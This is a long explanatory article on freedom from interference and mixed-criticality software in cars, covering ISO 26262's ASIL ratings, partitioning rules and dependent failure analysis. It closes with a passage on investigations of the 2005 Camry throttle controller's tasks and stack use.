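# Fault isolation and freedom from interference in road-vehicle software

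## Why cars run software of different criticality on one computer

A modern car contains dozens of computers, and their software is involved in almost everything the car does, from braking to playing the radio. Engineers develop that software with very different degrees of care, because a bug in the steering program can kill someone while a bug in the radio program is usually an annoyance. For decades, carmakers kept critical and uncritical programs apart by giving nearly every function its own computer. They now put many functions on a few powerful computers, where these programs may share a processor and memory.

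Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published its functional safety standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, in 2011. The current edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018), covers all series-production road vehicles except mopeds. A separate cybersecurity standard covers deliberate attacks, and ISO 21448 covers systems that are unsafe even when they behave as intended (Ward, 2024, *Developments in ISO 26262*).

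Under ISO 26262, software of different criticality may share a computer if the developer can show that the less critical part cannot make the more critical part fail. Engineers call that property freedom from interference (FFI) and the shared arrangement mixed criticality.

### From a hundred computers to a few

An electronic control unit (ECU) is a computer with a narrow job. It reads sensors, runs a program repeatedly, often many times a second, and drives motors, valves or displays. The ECU for electric power steering, for example, reads how hard the driver is turning the wheel and how fast the car is going, computes how much help the driver needs, and sends current to a motor that provides it. Such a program typically runs on a microcontroller, a modest chip that combines a processor, memory and input circuits.

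For a long time, carmakers added a new ECU for each new function. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou, 2026) reports that the most advanced cars ended up with over 100 ECUs. Their software depends on particular hardware, and their wiring is so complex that changing the car after purchase is difficult. But keeping functions on separate ECUs helped safety. If the radio's ECU crashed, the radio stopped, but the steering ECU shared little with it beyond a battery and perhaps a data cable.

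Carmakers have reduced the number of electronic control units (ECUs) in stages. In a domain architecture, one controller coordinates all the ECUs of a functional area, such as the powertrain or the entertainment system. In a zonal architecture, each controller serves a physical region of the car. The front-left controller, for example, handles the sensors and motors in that corner, which shortens the cables. Most of the decision-making then moves to one or a few central high-performance computers, and the zonal controllers mainly pass signals to and from them.

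Reduced wiring is the easiest reason to quantify. InsideEVs reports that the electric-car maker Rivian cut its ECUs from 17 to seven, which removed 1.6 miles of wire and 44 pounds of weight. Carmakers differ on how far to consolidate. According to DIGITIMES, Tesla and several technology firms favour a single central "vehicle brain", while most established manufacturers are leaning toward zonal designs or a mix of domains and zones, chiefly because these are cheaper.

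Carmakers also need more computing power. Mauser, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles*, reviewed 21 studies and found that driver assistance is a main reason for the change, because programs that interpret camera images push microcontrollers to their limits. Carmakers therefore turn to microprocessors, the faster, more complex chips found in phones and laptops, and often to a system-on-chip that combines both kinds. Another reason is easier updating. In an interview with Richardson (2026), in *Infineon on the shift from domain-based to zonal architecture*, Paula Jones of the chipmaker Infineon argued that carmakers who separate software from hardware can reuse it across models and update it more readily. Infineon has an interest in the change because it sells these chips, but Mauser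 and colleagues, some of whom work at Daimler Truck, also list updating among the limitations of the older designs.

The drawback is that programs of different criticality end up sharing a computer. Mauser and colleagues give the example of the dashboard's instrument cluster, which shows warnings the driver needs and increasingly shares a software architecture with the entertainment system. Even an ordinary ECU now holds tens to hundreds of interconnected software components, according to *Shedding Light onto Safety Integrity Level and Basic Software Constraints* (2026), and their safety ratings restrict which of them may run together and how their memory must be divided. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) describes the same trade-off for the whole car, where a central controller provides more computing power but more functions depend on it.

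ISO 26262 predates most of the shift to central computers. As Ward points out, its developers had self-contained systems such as braking or steering in mind, and a central computer makes it harder to decide where the system under analysis begins and ends.

### Fault, error and failure

Safety engineers distinguish between these three words, which people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech. The difference matters for separation because a designer can intervene at each stage.

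Power steering needs the car's speed because drivers want a lot of help when parking and very little on a motorway. If a program stores the speed in units of 1/512 km/h in a 16-bit variable, the largest number that fits is 65,535, or just under 128 km/h. At 130 km/h the program needs to store 66,560. The variable overflows, much as an old mileage counter rolls over to zero, leaving 66,560 − 65,536 = 1,024, or 2 km/h.

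- The **fault** is the abnormal condition that can make something fail. Here it is the choice of a variable that is too small. The fault is present from the day the programmer makes that choice, and it does nothing as long as the car stays below 128 km/h.
- The **error** is the discrepancy between a computed value and the correct one: 2 km/h in memory, 130 km/h on the road.
- The **failure** is the loss of intended behaviour. The speed program no longer delivers the speed, and the steering motor supplies parking-lot assistance on the motorway.

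One component's failure is a fault in the larger system, as ISO explains in the guidelines that accompany the standard. The speed program has failed as soon as it sends out the wrong number. For the steering system, that wrong number is a fault that a good design may still stop from spreading, for example by comparing it with the speed of each wheel and rejecting a drop from 128 to 0 km/h that takes only a few milliseconds.

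The overflow is a systematic fault, meaning it comes from a mistake in specification or design. Every car with that software has the fault and will show it under the same conditions. All software faults are systematic, and so are some hardware faults, such as a mistake in a chip's circuit layout. Random hardware faults arise in an individual device at an unpredictable time, because a part wears out or a stray particle upsets a memory cell. If a car is travelling at 100 km/h, the program stores its speed as 51,200. If the highest bit of that number flips from one to zero, the number becomes 18,432, and the steering receives a speed of 36 km/h. The driver would notice much the same effect as with the overflow.

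Random and systematic faults need different remedies, however. Designers can guard against random faults by running the same program on two processors and comparing the results at every step, an arrangement called lockstep. The comparison immediately reveals a flipped bit in one processor, but it misses the overflow because both processors compute 2 km/h. The main defence against systematic faults is careful development, with precise requirements, reviews, analysis and tests, including one above 128 km/h.

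Shared computers add another route to the same wrong number. The speed program may be flawless and the chip healthy, and a bug in the navigation software may still write a stray value into the place where the speed is stored. When one element's failure causes another's in this way, ISO calls it a cascading failure. ("Element" is the standard's word for a system or any part of one, down to a single unit of software.)

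### How a function gets its safety level

How much care a piece of software needs depends on what could happen if it went wrong. ISO 26262 accordingly assigns an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least stringent, to D, which determines the requirements and safety measures that apply. Functions whose risks don't call for an ASIL are rated QM, for "quality management", instead, and the developer's normal quality process is enough for them.

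The analysis starts from a hazard in a particular driving situation, and the engineers then rate three things:

- Severity is the harm to people if an accident follows, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries, survival uncertain).
- Exposure is how commonly the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, from E0 (practically never) to E4 (high probability, for instance more than a tenth of driving time).
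- Controllability is how well the driver or others could still avoid the harm, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The analysis assumes that the function has gone wrong, so it does not consider how likely the malfunction is. Exposure concerns the road and the traffic. The standard gives the result in a table, which matches the sum of the three digits when none of the ratings is zero. A sum of ten gives ASIL D, nine gives C, eight gives B, seven gives A, and anything lower gives QM. If any rating is zero, no ASIL is necessary.

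Power steering shows how a function reaches the highest safety level. Its motor could turn the wheels without a command while the car is driving fast in dense traffic. JTEKT, a steering manufacturer, gives its systems the highest rating on each scale because the car may move in a way the driver did not intend (S3), the danger exists during ordinary straight driving (E4), and a wrong output from the motor greatly interferes with control of the car (C3). The ratings add up to ten, which gives ASIL D.

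Other malfunctions of the same motor receive lower ASILs. Too much assistance, as in the overflow example, leaves the driver with some control, so an analyst might reasonably choose C2, which gives ASIL C. If the motor stops helping and the driver can still turn the wheel by hand, C1 and ASIL B are plausible. Software that can cause all three malfunctions has to meet the strictest level among them.

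At the other end of the scale is the motor that adjusts the front passenger's seat. A fault could make it slide the seat backwards on its own, into the knees of whoever sits behind. The likely harm is bruising (S1). People sit there often enough to justify E4, and nearly anyone can shift their legs or call out to the person in front (C1). The ratings add up to six, which makes the function QM. But an analyst who worries about a small child in the back might choose C2, and the motor's software would then have to meet ASIL A. The ratings rest on judgement, and changing one of them by a single step can change what the developer has to do.

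An ASIL D rating indicates how rigorously software was developed, not how often it will fail. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives, states its integrity levels in terms of probability. According to ISO, however, an ASIL is primarily about avoiding systematic faults, although it also involves numerical targets for random hardware failures.

### Raise everything, or separate

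If the steering function and a navigation program share a computer, and nothing prevents the navigation program from overwriting the speed value that the steering function uses, any mistake in the navigation program could cause a steering failure. The navigation program's QM rating then no longer means much. The carmaker can solve this problem in two ways.

One option is to develop all the software on the computer to the highest ASIL of anything on it. This can be sensible when the non-critical part is small, such as a few diagnostic routines in a steering ECU. It is hardly feasible for an entertainment system. Such systems contain maps, media players and wireless connections, often running on Linux, and much of the code comes from people who never worked to a vehicle safety standard. Ward lists the wish to reuse complex existing software, including Linux, among the current difficulties for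 ISO 26262, because such components may have no record of being developed for safety. The carmaker would have to reconstruct the missing evidence for code that others wrote and keep it valid through every update.

The alternative is to leave the navigation program at QM and prove that it cannot disturb the steering. If the proof is sound, the expensive methods apply only to the critical software and to whatever enforces the separation, and the entertainment team can ship a new media player without reopening the steering's safety case. These benefits make mixed criticality attractive.

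Separation also reduces performance. Mauser and colleagues report that reserving private memory and cache for particular programs makes their timing more predictable and limits interference, but fixing the division at design time limits how much work can run in parallel. If a carmaker reserves half a chip for steering, the navigation system cannot use that half's idle capacity. Enough separation would amount to putting two computers in one package, which would lose some of the savings that motivated the shared computer.

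### The hardware that separation relies on

A **core** is the part of a processor that carries out instructions, and a chip may have one or many. When several programs share a core, the operating system switches between them quickly enough that they appear to run at once. A program that holds the core for too long can delay the others even if it never accesses their data.

Most processors distinguish at least two levels of authority. Code running in **privileged mode**, normally the core of the operating system, can change hardware settings. Ordinary programs cannot, and if one attempts a forbidden operation, the processor interrupts it and returns control to the operating system. Without this distinction, a faulty program could switch off the protections meant to contain it.

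A **memory protection unit**, or MPU, often protects the data. It holds a short list of address ranges that the running program may read or write, and it checks each access by the core against the list. The operating system loads a new list when it switches programs. If the navigation program tries to write to the address where the vehicle speed is stored, the MPU blocks the write and reports the violation to the operating system, which can stop or restart the program. Larger processors use a memory management unit for a similar purpose, and it also translates the addresses that programs use into physical ones.

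With **direct memory access** (DMA), a device such as a network controller copies data into memory without going through the core, which saves the core a great deal of work. An MPU inside the core cannot block these transfers. A program that gives the network controller the wrong destination address could therefore still overwrite the speed, unless the chip also checks the device's accesses to memory.

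A **cache** is a small, fast memory close to the core that keeps copies of recently used data. Cores often share a cache, so a busy navigation program can push the steering program's data out of it. The steering program then has to fetch the data from main memory, which gives it the correct values but takes longer. A **bus** is a shared connection over which cores, memory and devices exchange data. The word also covers the cables that link ECUs. On either kind of bus, heavy traffic from one sender can delay the others, and late steering assistance may be as bad as the wrong amount.

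A **watchdog** is a timer, often on a separate chip, that resets the computer unless the software reports in correctly and on time. It is good at catching programs that have hung, but a simple watchdog will not catch the overflow, because a program can calculate a speed of 2 km/h while the car is at motorway speed and still report in on time.

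## ISO 26262: the definition and the rule for sharing a computer

ISO 26262 has twelve parts, and the rule for sharing a computer draws on three of them. Part 1 defines the vocabulary, Part 9 sets the criteria under which elements with different safety ratings may coexist, and Part 6 applies those criteria to software. The current second edition, from December 2018, extended the standard to trucks, buses and motorcycles and added guidance on chips and on failures that affect several elements at once.

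A company that claims compliance has to meet every requirement, unless it can show that one does not apply to its project or can justify the exception to an evaluator. Notes, examples and informative annexes are not binding. ISO describes them as guidance and warns against treating them as complete. Much of the detail about interference is in these notes and annexes, so two companies can both comply but protect their software quite differently.

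### How the terms fit together

The definition of freedom from interference uses the concept of a dependent failure. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, a glossary of the standard's terms, describes failures as dependent if the probability that they occur together is not the product of their separate probabilities (for failures A and B, P(A and B) ≠ P(A) × P(B)).

Suppose that each of two speed sensors fails in one car in 10,000 per year. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail in the same year in about one car in 100 million. But if the sensors share a power supply that fails in one car in 100,000 per year, they fail together in at least one car in 100,000, which is at least a thousand times as often.

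That is a common cause failure, in which one event or root cause makes several elements fail without any of them causing the others to fail. A short circuit in the first sensor that pulled down a data line the second one needs would instead be a cascading failure. A common mode failure is a special case of common cause failure in which the elements fail in the same manner. ISO's example is a system that compares two temperature sensors and raises an alarm if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift by the same amount, the comparison does not detect the error.

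The two architectural properties follow from these kinds of failure:

- **Freedom from interference** is the absence of cascading failures between elements that could violate a safety requirement.
- **Independence** is the absence of both cascading and common cause failures that could do so.

Independent elements are therefore always free from interference, but elements can be free from interference without being independent. For example, two programs may be unable to access each other's memory or take each other's processor time, yet both stop when the chip's clock fails.

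Neither property rules out every dependent failure, as the safety consultancy exida points out in a guide to the 2011 definitions. If the navigation program crashes and the audio system stops playing spoken directions as a result, the failure has cascaded, but the two programs are still free from interference if no safety requirement depends on the spoken directions. To classify a pair of elements, an engineer can first check whether any failure of one would make the other fail and violate a safety requirement. If so, the pair has neither property. If not, but a single cause could make both fail and violate a safety requirement, the pair has freedom from interference without independence.

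The second edition (ISO, 2018) extended the definition of a cascading failure to cover failures that spread between elements of different items, which matters for central computers. "Item" is the standard's word for the system or group of systems that provides a function of the vehicle, such as steering. The 2011 definition covered only failures that spread within one item. Read literally, it excluded a navigation failure that disabled the steering, unless the carmaker had defined both as parts of one item.

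The first edition treated cascading and common cause failures as mutually exclusive, but a note in the second allows a cascading failure to be the root cause of a common cause failure. For example, if a power-management program fails and switches off two cameras, the failure cascades from the program to each camera, but an engineer who looks only at the two cameras sees a common cause failure. The classification depends on which elements the engineer is comparing, so it helps to name them before classifying the failure.

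### The coexistence criteria

The choice between raising all the software to the highest ASIL and separating it comes from clause 7.4.8 of Part 6, according to AUTOSAR's overview of functional safety measures (2024). AUTOSAR is the consortium behind the standard software architecture for ECUs.

The criteria are in clause 6 of Part 9 and apply to both hardware and software. A developer may keep a component's QM rating only with evidence that the component cannot violate, directly or indirectly, any safety requirement of the larger element that contains it. To keep a component at a low ASIL, the developer needs evidence that it cannot interfere with any component of a higher ASIL. Without this evidence, the component takes the highest ASIL among those it might disturb. The criteria include no tolerable rate of interference. In practice, the evidence is an argument about the mechanisms that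 block each route of interference, backed by tests.

Clause 6 uses "interference" more narrowly than Part 1 suggests. According to exida, the word there covers only cascading failures that spread from a component with no ASIL or a lower ASIL to a component with a higher ASIL. Two ASIL B components cannot "interfere" with each other in this sense, although they may well lack freedom from interference as Part 1 defines it. exida suggests that "ASIL Up Level Interference" would have been a clearer name.

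A central computer might run four programs: navigation (QM), headlamp control (ASIL B), the speed display (ASIL B) and steering assistance (ASIL D). The table applies exida's distinction to every pair in both directions, on the assumption that nothing separates the programs and that any program with an ASIL violates one of its own safety requirements if it fails.

| Program that fails first | Effect on navigation (QM) | Effect on headlamps (B) | Effect on speed display (B) | Effect on steering (D) |
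|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (QM) | – | Interference | Interference | Interference |
| Headlamps (B) | Neither | – | Only a lack of FFI | Interference |
| Speed display (B) | Neither | Only a lack of FFI | – | Interference |
| Steering (D) | Neither | Only a lack of FFI | Only a lack of FFI | – |

"Neither" appears in the navigation column because a QM program has no safety requirement to violate. Five of the twelve directions count as interference, and the coexistence criteria require evidence against those five. If the developer can block all of them except the route from navigation to the headlamps, the navigation program has to meet ASIL B. If the route from the headlamps to the steering is also open, a navigation bug could reach the steering in two steps, which is why the criteria mention indirect violations.

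The four cells that show only a lack of FFI are easy to neglect. The criteria probably rest on the idea that the interfering program was developed at least as carefully as the program it disturbs. But the developers of an ASIL D steering program concentrated on steering hazards, and they may never have examined whether one of its faults could switch off the headlamps. Electronic Design's *Protect Software Components From Interference In ISO 26262 Systems* accordingly counts failures between equal ASILs, and from a higher ASIL to a lower one, as interference that can violate a safety requirement.

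A drawing from the standard itself supports that wider usage. The drawing, which TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021) reproduces, shows one element interfering with another simply because its failure makes the other fail, and it doesn't mention ASILs. TASKING sells development tools for vehicle software, but the drawing carries ISO's copyright. exida's reading is sound for clause 6, but applying it to the rest of the standard would be risky. A developer who writes "no interference" in a safety case should state which directions of interference the claim covers.

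### What a software partition has to satisfy

The usual way to keep low-rated software apart is to put it in its own partition. Clause 7.4.9 of Part 6 attaches four conditions to this method:

- The partitions must use shared resources in a way that preserves freedom from interference. The accompanying notes explain that one partition cannot change another's code or data. Nor can it affect the service that another partition gets from a shared resource, including how often, how promptly and for how long that partition gets access.
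- At ASIL D, dedicated hardware features or an equivalent means must support the partitioning. The memory protection unit is the standard example.
- The software that implements the partitioning must meet the highest ASIL of any requirement in the partitions.
- The developer must produce evidence, during integration and verification, that the partitioning is effective.

The first condition is the broadest. A design may meet it for memory but fail it for time, because a memory protection unit cannot stop a program from occupying the core for too long. According to the notes, tasks inside one partition are also not protected from each other, so a developer cannot put the navigation and steering programs in the same partition and claim that they are separated.

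The hardware condition applies only at ASIL D. If a computer's most critical program is ASIL C, the developer may in principle rely on software checks alone, but the checking software must then meet ASIL C. The phrase "equivalent means" could allow this approach even at ASIL D, but the developer would have to explain how software can reliably contain a fault in other software with the same memory access.

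The third condition determines much of the cost. On the four-program computer, the operating system usually enforces the partitions, so its relevant parts must meet ASIL D even if most of the programs it runs are QM. AUTOSAR likewise classes its own protection mechanisms as safety-related. It also warns that using its architecture does not make a system compliant with ISO 26262, and that developers can still build unsafe systems with it.

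### The fault lists in Annex D

Annex D of Part 6, which is informative, gives examples of faults through which one software element can disturb another. It sorts them into three groups: memory, timing and execution, and exchange of information. AUTOSAR uses the same material but separates timing from execution.

The **memory** list has four entries:

- corruption of content
- reading or writing memory that belongs to another element
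- inconsistent data, for instance because one program updates the data while another is reading it
- overflow or underflow of the stack, the area where a program keeps its temporary data

A program can read inconsistent data even if no program writes to the wrong memory. For example, if one program is reading the speeds of the four wheels during hard braking and another updates them halfway through, the first gets two old speeds and two new ones. It may then wrongly detect that two wheels are starting to lock.

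The **timing and execution** list covers these effects:

- blocked execution
- deadlock, in which programs wait for each other forever
- livelock, in which they keep reacting to each other without making progress
- incorrect allocation of execution time
- incorrect synchronisation between software elements

A watchdog detects a steering program that stops altogether, but a program that runs slightly late, or on time with data from the previous cycle, is harder to detect.

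The list for **exchange of information** is the longest. It covers data that one element sends to another, whether over a cable or inside the computer:

- repetition, loss or delay of information
- insertion of information that no legitimate sender produced
- masquerading, in which a receiver takes data from one sender for another's, or incorrect addressing
- incorrect sequence
- corruption
- different information reaching different receivers of the same message
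- information reaching only some of its receivers
- blocked access to the communication channel

A repeated message can be as harmful as a corrupted one. If the steering program keeps receiving an old speed of 30 km/h while the car accelerates, every message looks valid and the driver gets too much assistance.

None of the three lists covers data that arrive intact and on time but were wrong from the start. In the overflow example, the speed program sends its wrong value on time to the right receiver. The steering fails as a result, so this is a cascading failure and falls under the definition of FFI. Partitioning can't prevent it, because the steering program is supposed to use that value. Either the steering program has to check whether the speed is plausible, or the speed program has to meet the steering function's ASIL. Under ISO 26262, elements inherit the ASIL of the safety requirements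 they implement, and this applies to a program that supplies the speed for steering.

### Searching for dependent failures

Annex D helps engineers think of routes for interference, but Part 9 also requires a systematic search, called dependent failure analysis (Clause 7). According to Semiconductor Engineering, this analysis aims to find single events or causes that could defeat a required independence or freedom from interference and so violate a safety requirement.

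The analysis begins with the claims the design relies on, such as "the navigation program cannot disturb the steering" or "these two sensors do not fail together". For each claim, the engineers look for a plausible cause that would make it false. They consider random hardware faults, development mistakes, manufacturing, repair, temperature and shared supplies. If they find such a cause, they either change the design or add a measure that controls the effect, and then verify that the measure works.

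On the four-program computer, this search would quickly find the core, the main memory, the clock and the operating system. It should also find less obvious links, such as a logging service that all four programs call, or a storage driver that makes every caller wait while it writes. Analog Devices' *freedom from interference control of mixed asil criticalities*, a chipmaker's account of the same problem inside a chip, calls the analysis resource-intensive. The company's engineers examine every sub-part of the design to see whether anything in a QM channel could make a connected ASIL channel fail.

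The result depends on which routes the engineers think of. A completed analysis shows only that they found no unblocked route, and someone who knows the storage driver better might still find one.

### Splitting a requirement between elements

Unlike coexistence, which concerns programs with different jobs, ASIL decomposition concerns two elements that serve the same safety requirement, and its conditions are stricter. The developer gives each element a requirement that is sufficient by itself to satisfy the original one. Each element can have a lower ASIL because both would have to fail before the original requirement is violated.

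ISO's guidelines use an airbag design to illustrate safety concepts in general, and it also shows this principle. The safety goal is that the airbag deploys only in a crash that calls for it. The design has two independent accelerometers, facing in different directions, and two independent firing circuits. The airbag fires only if both circuits close, so either channel alone can prevent an unwanted deployment.

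Part 9 permits these splits:

| Original requirement | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| ASIL A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets is the ASIL of the original safety goal. If QM counts as zero and A to D as one to four, the two new levels always add up to the level being split. This is only a way to remember the table, since ASILs are not quantities. Engineers may split a requirement more than once, so a C(D) requirement can become B(D) and A(D).

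The lower levels are justified only if the two elements are unlikely to fail together, which is why decomposition needs independence and coexistence does not. Suppose two programs each compute the car's speed at ASIL B(D), in separate partitions that prevent either from disturbing the other. They have freedom from interference, but if each stores the same value in a 16-bit variable, both variables overflow together, and comparing the programs' outputs misses the error, as it does in lockstep. For this reason, ISO warns that duplicating a device or a program is generally not enough to reduce the ASIL. The developer would have to show by dependent failure analysis that the copies are sufficiently independent, or that their common causes lead to a safe state. If neither is possible, both elements keep the original ASIL.

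Independence is hard to achieve on a shared computer because two programs on one core depend on the same clock, memory and operating system, and a fault in any of these could make both fail. Part 9 therefore requires developers who decompose a software requirement to check independence at the system level. The shared parts must still meet the original requirement's integrity level, and in general so must a component that chooses between the two channels.

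Often the two elements are a function and a safety mechanism that monitors it. ISO recommends giving the mechanism the higher of the two levels because it is usually smaller and less complex than the function. In the most extreme split, the function is QM(D) and the mechanism is D(D). Engine developers use a related arrangement for the electronic throttle, where a separate program checks the torque that the main program produces.

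Decomposition also leaves the numerical targets for random hardware failures unchanged, and the independent reviews and audits stay at the level of the original safety goal. If switching off an element would not prevent a violation of that goal, the developer has to show that the redundant elements will remain sufficiently available. For example, switching off an airbag channel prevents an unwanted deployment, but switching off the steering assistance may itself be dangerous.

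### Can a program that works correctly interfere?

In *A question about ISO26262* (February 2017), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, David Haworth raised a problem with the definition of FFI. Haworth develops operating-system kernels at the automotive software company Elektrobit. FFI is the absence of certain cascading failures, which start with the failure of an element. The 2011 edition defined failure as an element losing the ability to perform a function as required. But an element can make another one fail while still performing its own function as required. In that case no cascading failure has occurred, and the definition would appear to be satisfied despite the interference.

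A navigation program's specification might allow it three seconds to compute a route. The program finishes in two, but for 40 milliseconds of that time it holds the core that the steering program needs every 10 milliseconds, so the steering program misses several cycles. The navigation program never violated its specification, so on a literal reading of the 2011 text the two programs are free from interference.

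Drew Rae (2017), replying from Griffith University, thought the wording was left over from the older industrial standard IEC 61508. Rae proposed reading "failure" as an inability to meet requirements, including safety requirements. Under that reading, an element that floods another with messages has failed, even if it does its own job well. Rae added that refusing to fix such an element because it has not technically failed points to worse problems than the standard's wording.

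This is enough for people who want to build a safe car, and most safety standards depend on such good will. But somebody must still have specified that the navigation program must release the core within a certain time. If that is a safety requirement on the navigation program, the program should have an ASIL, and the developer again has to raise the ASIL of everything on the computer.

Martyn Thomas (2017) gave the more practical answer. He agreed that an element can meet its functional specification while taking too many processor cycles, holding a shared resource or using storage that another element also uses. But assessing everything that every element might do is generally impractical. Engineers need to show that lower-assurance elements cannot disrupt the critical functions, which generally requires architectural protection, such as separate processors or a highly reliable scheduler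 and supervisor. The time limit then becomes a requirement on the scheduler, which cuts off the navigation program at the limit whether or not its request for 40 milliseconds counts as a failure.

David Ward (2017) reported that the second edition of the standard was likely to include more on "dependent failure initiators". He believed the proposed guidance would cover elements that operate normally but still cause problems for other elements, for example through a timing conflict.

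The 2018 edition added this material. It defines a dependent failure initiator as a single root cause that makes several elements fail through coupling factors, the characteristics or relationships that link their failures. Part 9 gained an annex, Annex C in the ISO contents list, with a framework for identifying dependent failures. The framework sorts coupling factors into classes such as shared resources, shared information inputs, communication and unintended interfaces. A companion annex in Part 6, Annex E, covers applying the analysis to software architecture. An engineer who works through the classes would identify the shared core under "shared resources" without first finding a broken program.

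However, the definition of a cascading failure still begins with the failure of an element, and both annexes are informative. The new edition also describes failure as the end of an element's intended behaviour. This comes closer to Rae's reading, because a navigation program that starves the steering software of resources is not behaving as intended. Haworth's objection therefore holds only if the definition is read very literally, but it does show that tests of separation should include healthy programs under heavy load as well as faulty ones.

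### The third edition

ISO reviewed the second edition in 2024 and confirmed it, and now marks Part 6 for revision in its catalogue. DIN, the German standards institute, gives 21 October 2024 as the start date of the third-edition project in its *Road vehicles* entry for Part 2.

The public listings show some parts further along than others. The comment period on the second working drafts of Part 1 (vocabulary) and Part 9 (which contains the coexistence criteria) closed on 3 March 2026, and both parts were still listed at that stage at the end of July. On 14 October 2026, a twelve-week ballot opened on the draft international standards for Part 5, which covers hardware requirements, and Part 8, which includes the rules for qualifying existing software components. National standards bodies have until early January 2027 to vote on them. In January 2024, Ward estimated that the new edition would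 appear in the last quarter of 2027, which is compatible with the ballot dates.

According to DIN, the title of Part 3 is to change from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level" in the new edition. The item therefore seems likely to remain the basic unit of analysis, although its boundary is hard to draw around a central computer. Ward also listed demonstrating freedom from interference in cars with such computers among the challenges for the new edition.

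## Toyota's throttle controller: what investigators found about its tasks and memory

Toyota designed the engine computer of the 2005 Camry before ISO 26262 existed, and outsiders later examined it in unusual detail. NASA engineers studied it in 2010 for the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Software experts working for people suing Toyota then spent about 18 months studying the source code. The two groups disagreed about whether the electronics were a likely cause of crashes. Their work also shows how 24 tasks shared one memory, and how a fault in one place could stop a task elsewhere.

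### Two chips and 24 tasks

The throttle valve controls how much air enters an engine and therefore how much power it produces. In older Camrys, the accelerator pedal moved the valve through a mechanical linkage. From the 2002 model year, sensors measured the pedal's position, an engine control module computed the throttle angle, and a motor turned the valve (NASA, *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, 2011).

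The module contains two chips that run software. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Michael Barr's slides for a later trial, lists 24 tasks on the main processor. A task is a program that the operating system schedules separately. Some tasks time the sparks in each cylinder, and others measure wheel or engine speed. The most important one, called "Task X" in the trial documents, calculates how far the throttle should be open and writes the angle into a variable, which the software recalculates every 8 milliseconds. A separate motor-control task reads the variable and turns the valve.

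Toyota added several protections, including a watchdog for the main processor. NASA also counted five fail-safe modes, ranging from limited pedal control to engine shutdown. For example, if one of the two pedal sensors fails, the controller limits the throttle to about 18 degrees, compared with 84 when fully open.

The second chip, the ESP-B2, monitors the main processor, but it also converts the signals from both pedal sensors into digital values. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who testified against Toyota, considered the chip a single point of failure, a part whose failure alone can make the system dangerous. The federal judge James Selna set out the argument in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices* (2013): if the converter fails, the two pedal readings can match and still be wrong, so comparing them does not reveal the error. The monitoring program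 is on the same chip and may fail with the converter. Koopman describes such parts as belonging to one fault containment region, an area in which a single fault may affect everything.

### NASA's search for an electronic cause

Between 2003 and 2009, NHTSA repeatedly investigated reports of Toyotas accelerating without the driver's intention. These investigations led to four recalls, for floor mats that could trap the accelerator and for pedals that could stick or catch, according to *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015). Many complaints fitted none of these explanations. From 2000 to 2010, the agency received 9,698 reports of unintended acceleration across all makes, including 3,054 about Toyotas and 831 about Camrys. NHTSA asked NASA whether the electronics could be responsible.

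The NASA team focused on the 2005 Camry and began by assuming that its electronics contained a flaw. They ran automated tools over more than 280,000 lines of code, modelled the critical throttle functions, and checked the models on a bench with a real pedal, control module and throttle. They also tested six cars whose owners had complained, exposing them to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels. The interference slowed or stalled some engines but never made one speed up.

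Tin whiskers, which are tiny metal crystals, had grown inside one pedal, and one whisker had partly short-circuited the two sensor outputs. NASA concluded that a second, very specific electrical fault could then theoretically open the throttle, but found no sign in warranty records that such faults were occurring. The team also looked for a software failure that would open the throttle by more than 5 degrees with the pedal released, keep fuel and ignition working properly, and leave no fault code. They found no path through the code that would produce such a failure.

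NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers had reported. It added that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing can show that such complex software has no errors. The public statements were less guarded. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's announcement, NASA's Michael Kirsch said the agency had found "no evidence" that an electronic malfunction caused large unintended accelerations. Toyota said it had designed and tested its system so that acceleration without a command "cannot occur" in the real world.

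The study had limits that matter for interference between tasks. The team did not assess timing margins, and they could not observe what happened inside the control module's hardware during tests. According to Barr, they also relied on three incorrect beliefs about memory:

- NASA reported that the software protected the throttle variables by storing several copies. Barr found that some of the most critical values had no second copy.
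- Barr says NASA was under the impression, from what it had been told, that the main processor's memory could detect and correct flipped bits. It had no such hardware.
- Toyota told NASA that the software used less than half of the stack. Barr's own analysis left almost no margin.

### How a stack overflow reaches another task

Barr (2013) writes in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* that lawyers for people suing Toyota hired him about half a year after he wrote about NASA's report. He and his colleagues read the code in a secure room in Maryland.

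When one function calls another, the program adds a block to its stack of temporary data, with room for the new function's variables and the address to return to. It removes the block when the function finishes. Since the stack has a fixed size, developers must work out the longest chain of calls that can occur. If a longer chain occurs, the program keeps writing into the memory next to the stack.

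The Camry's stack had 4,096 bytes. Toyota's figure for the worst case was 41%, or about 1,680 bytes. Barr's was 94%, or about 3,850 bytes, which leaves fewer than 250. He attributed the difference to three omissions:

- calls made through pointers, where the program looks up which function to call only as it runs
- about 350 library and assembly-language functions
- the data that the operating system saves on the stack when it switches between tasks

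Barr's 94% figure does not include recursion, in which a function calls itself. Each call adds another block to the stack, and the number of calls may depend on data that exist only while the program is running. Suppose each call takes 40 bytes. The stack would overflow on the 61st call using Toyota's figure, but on the seventh using Barr's. MISRA-C, the car industry's rules for programming in C, prohibits recursion, but Barr found it in the Camry code. Toyota also left out a run-time check on stack use, although the cheaper 2005 Corolla had one.

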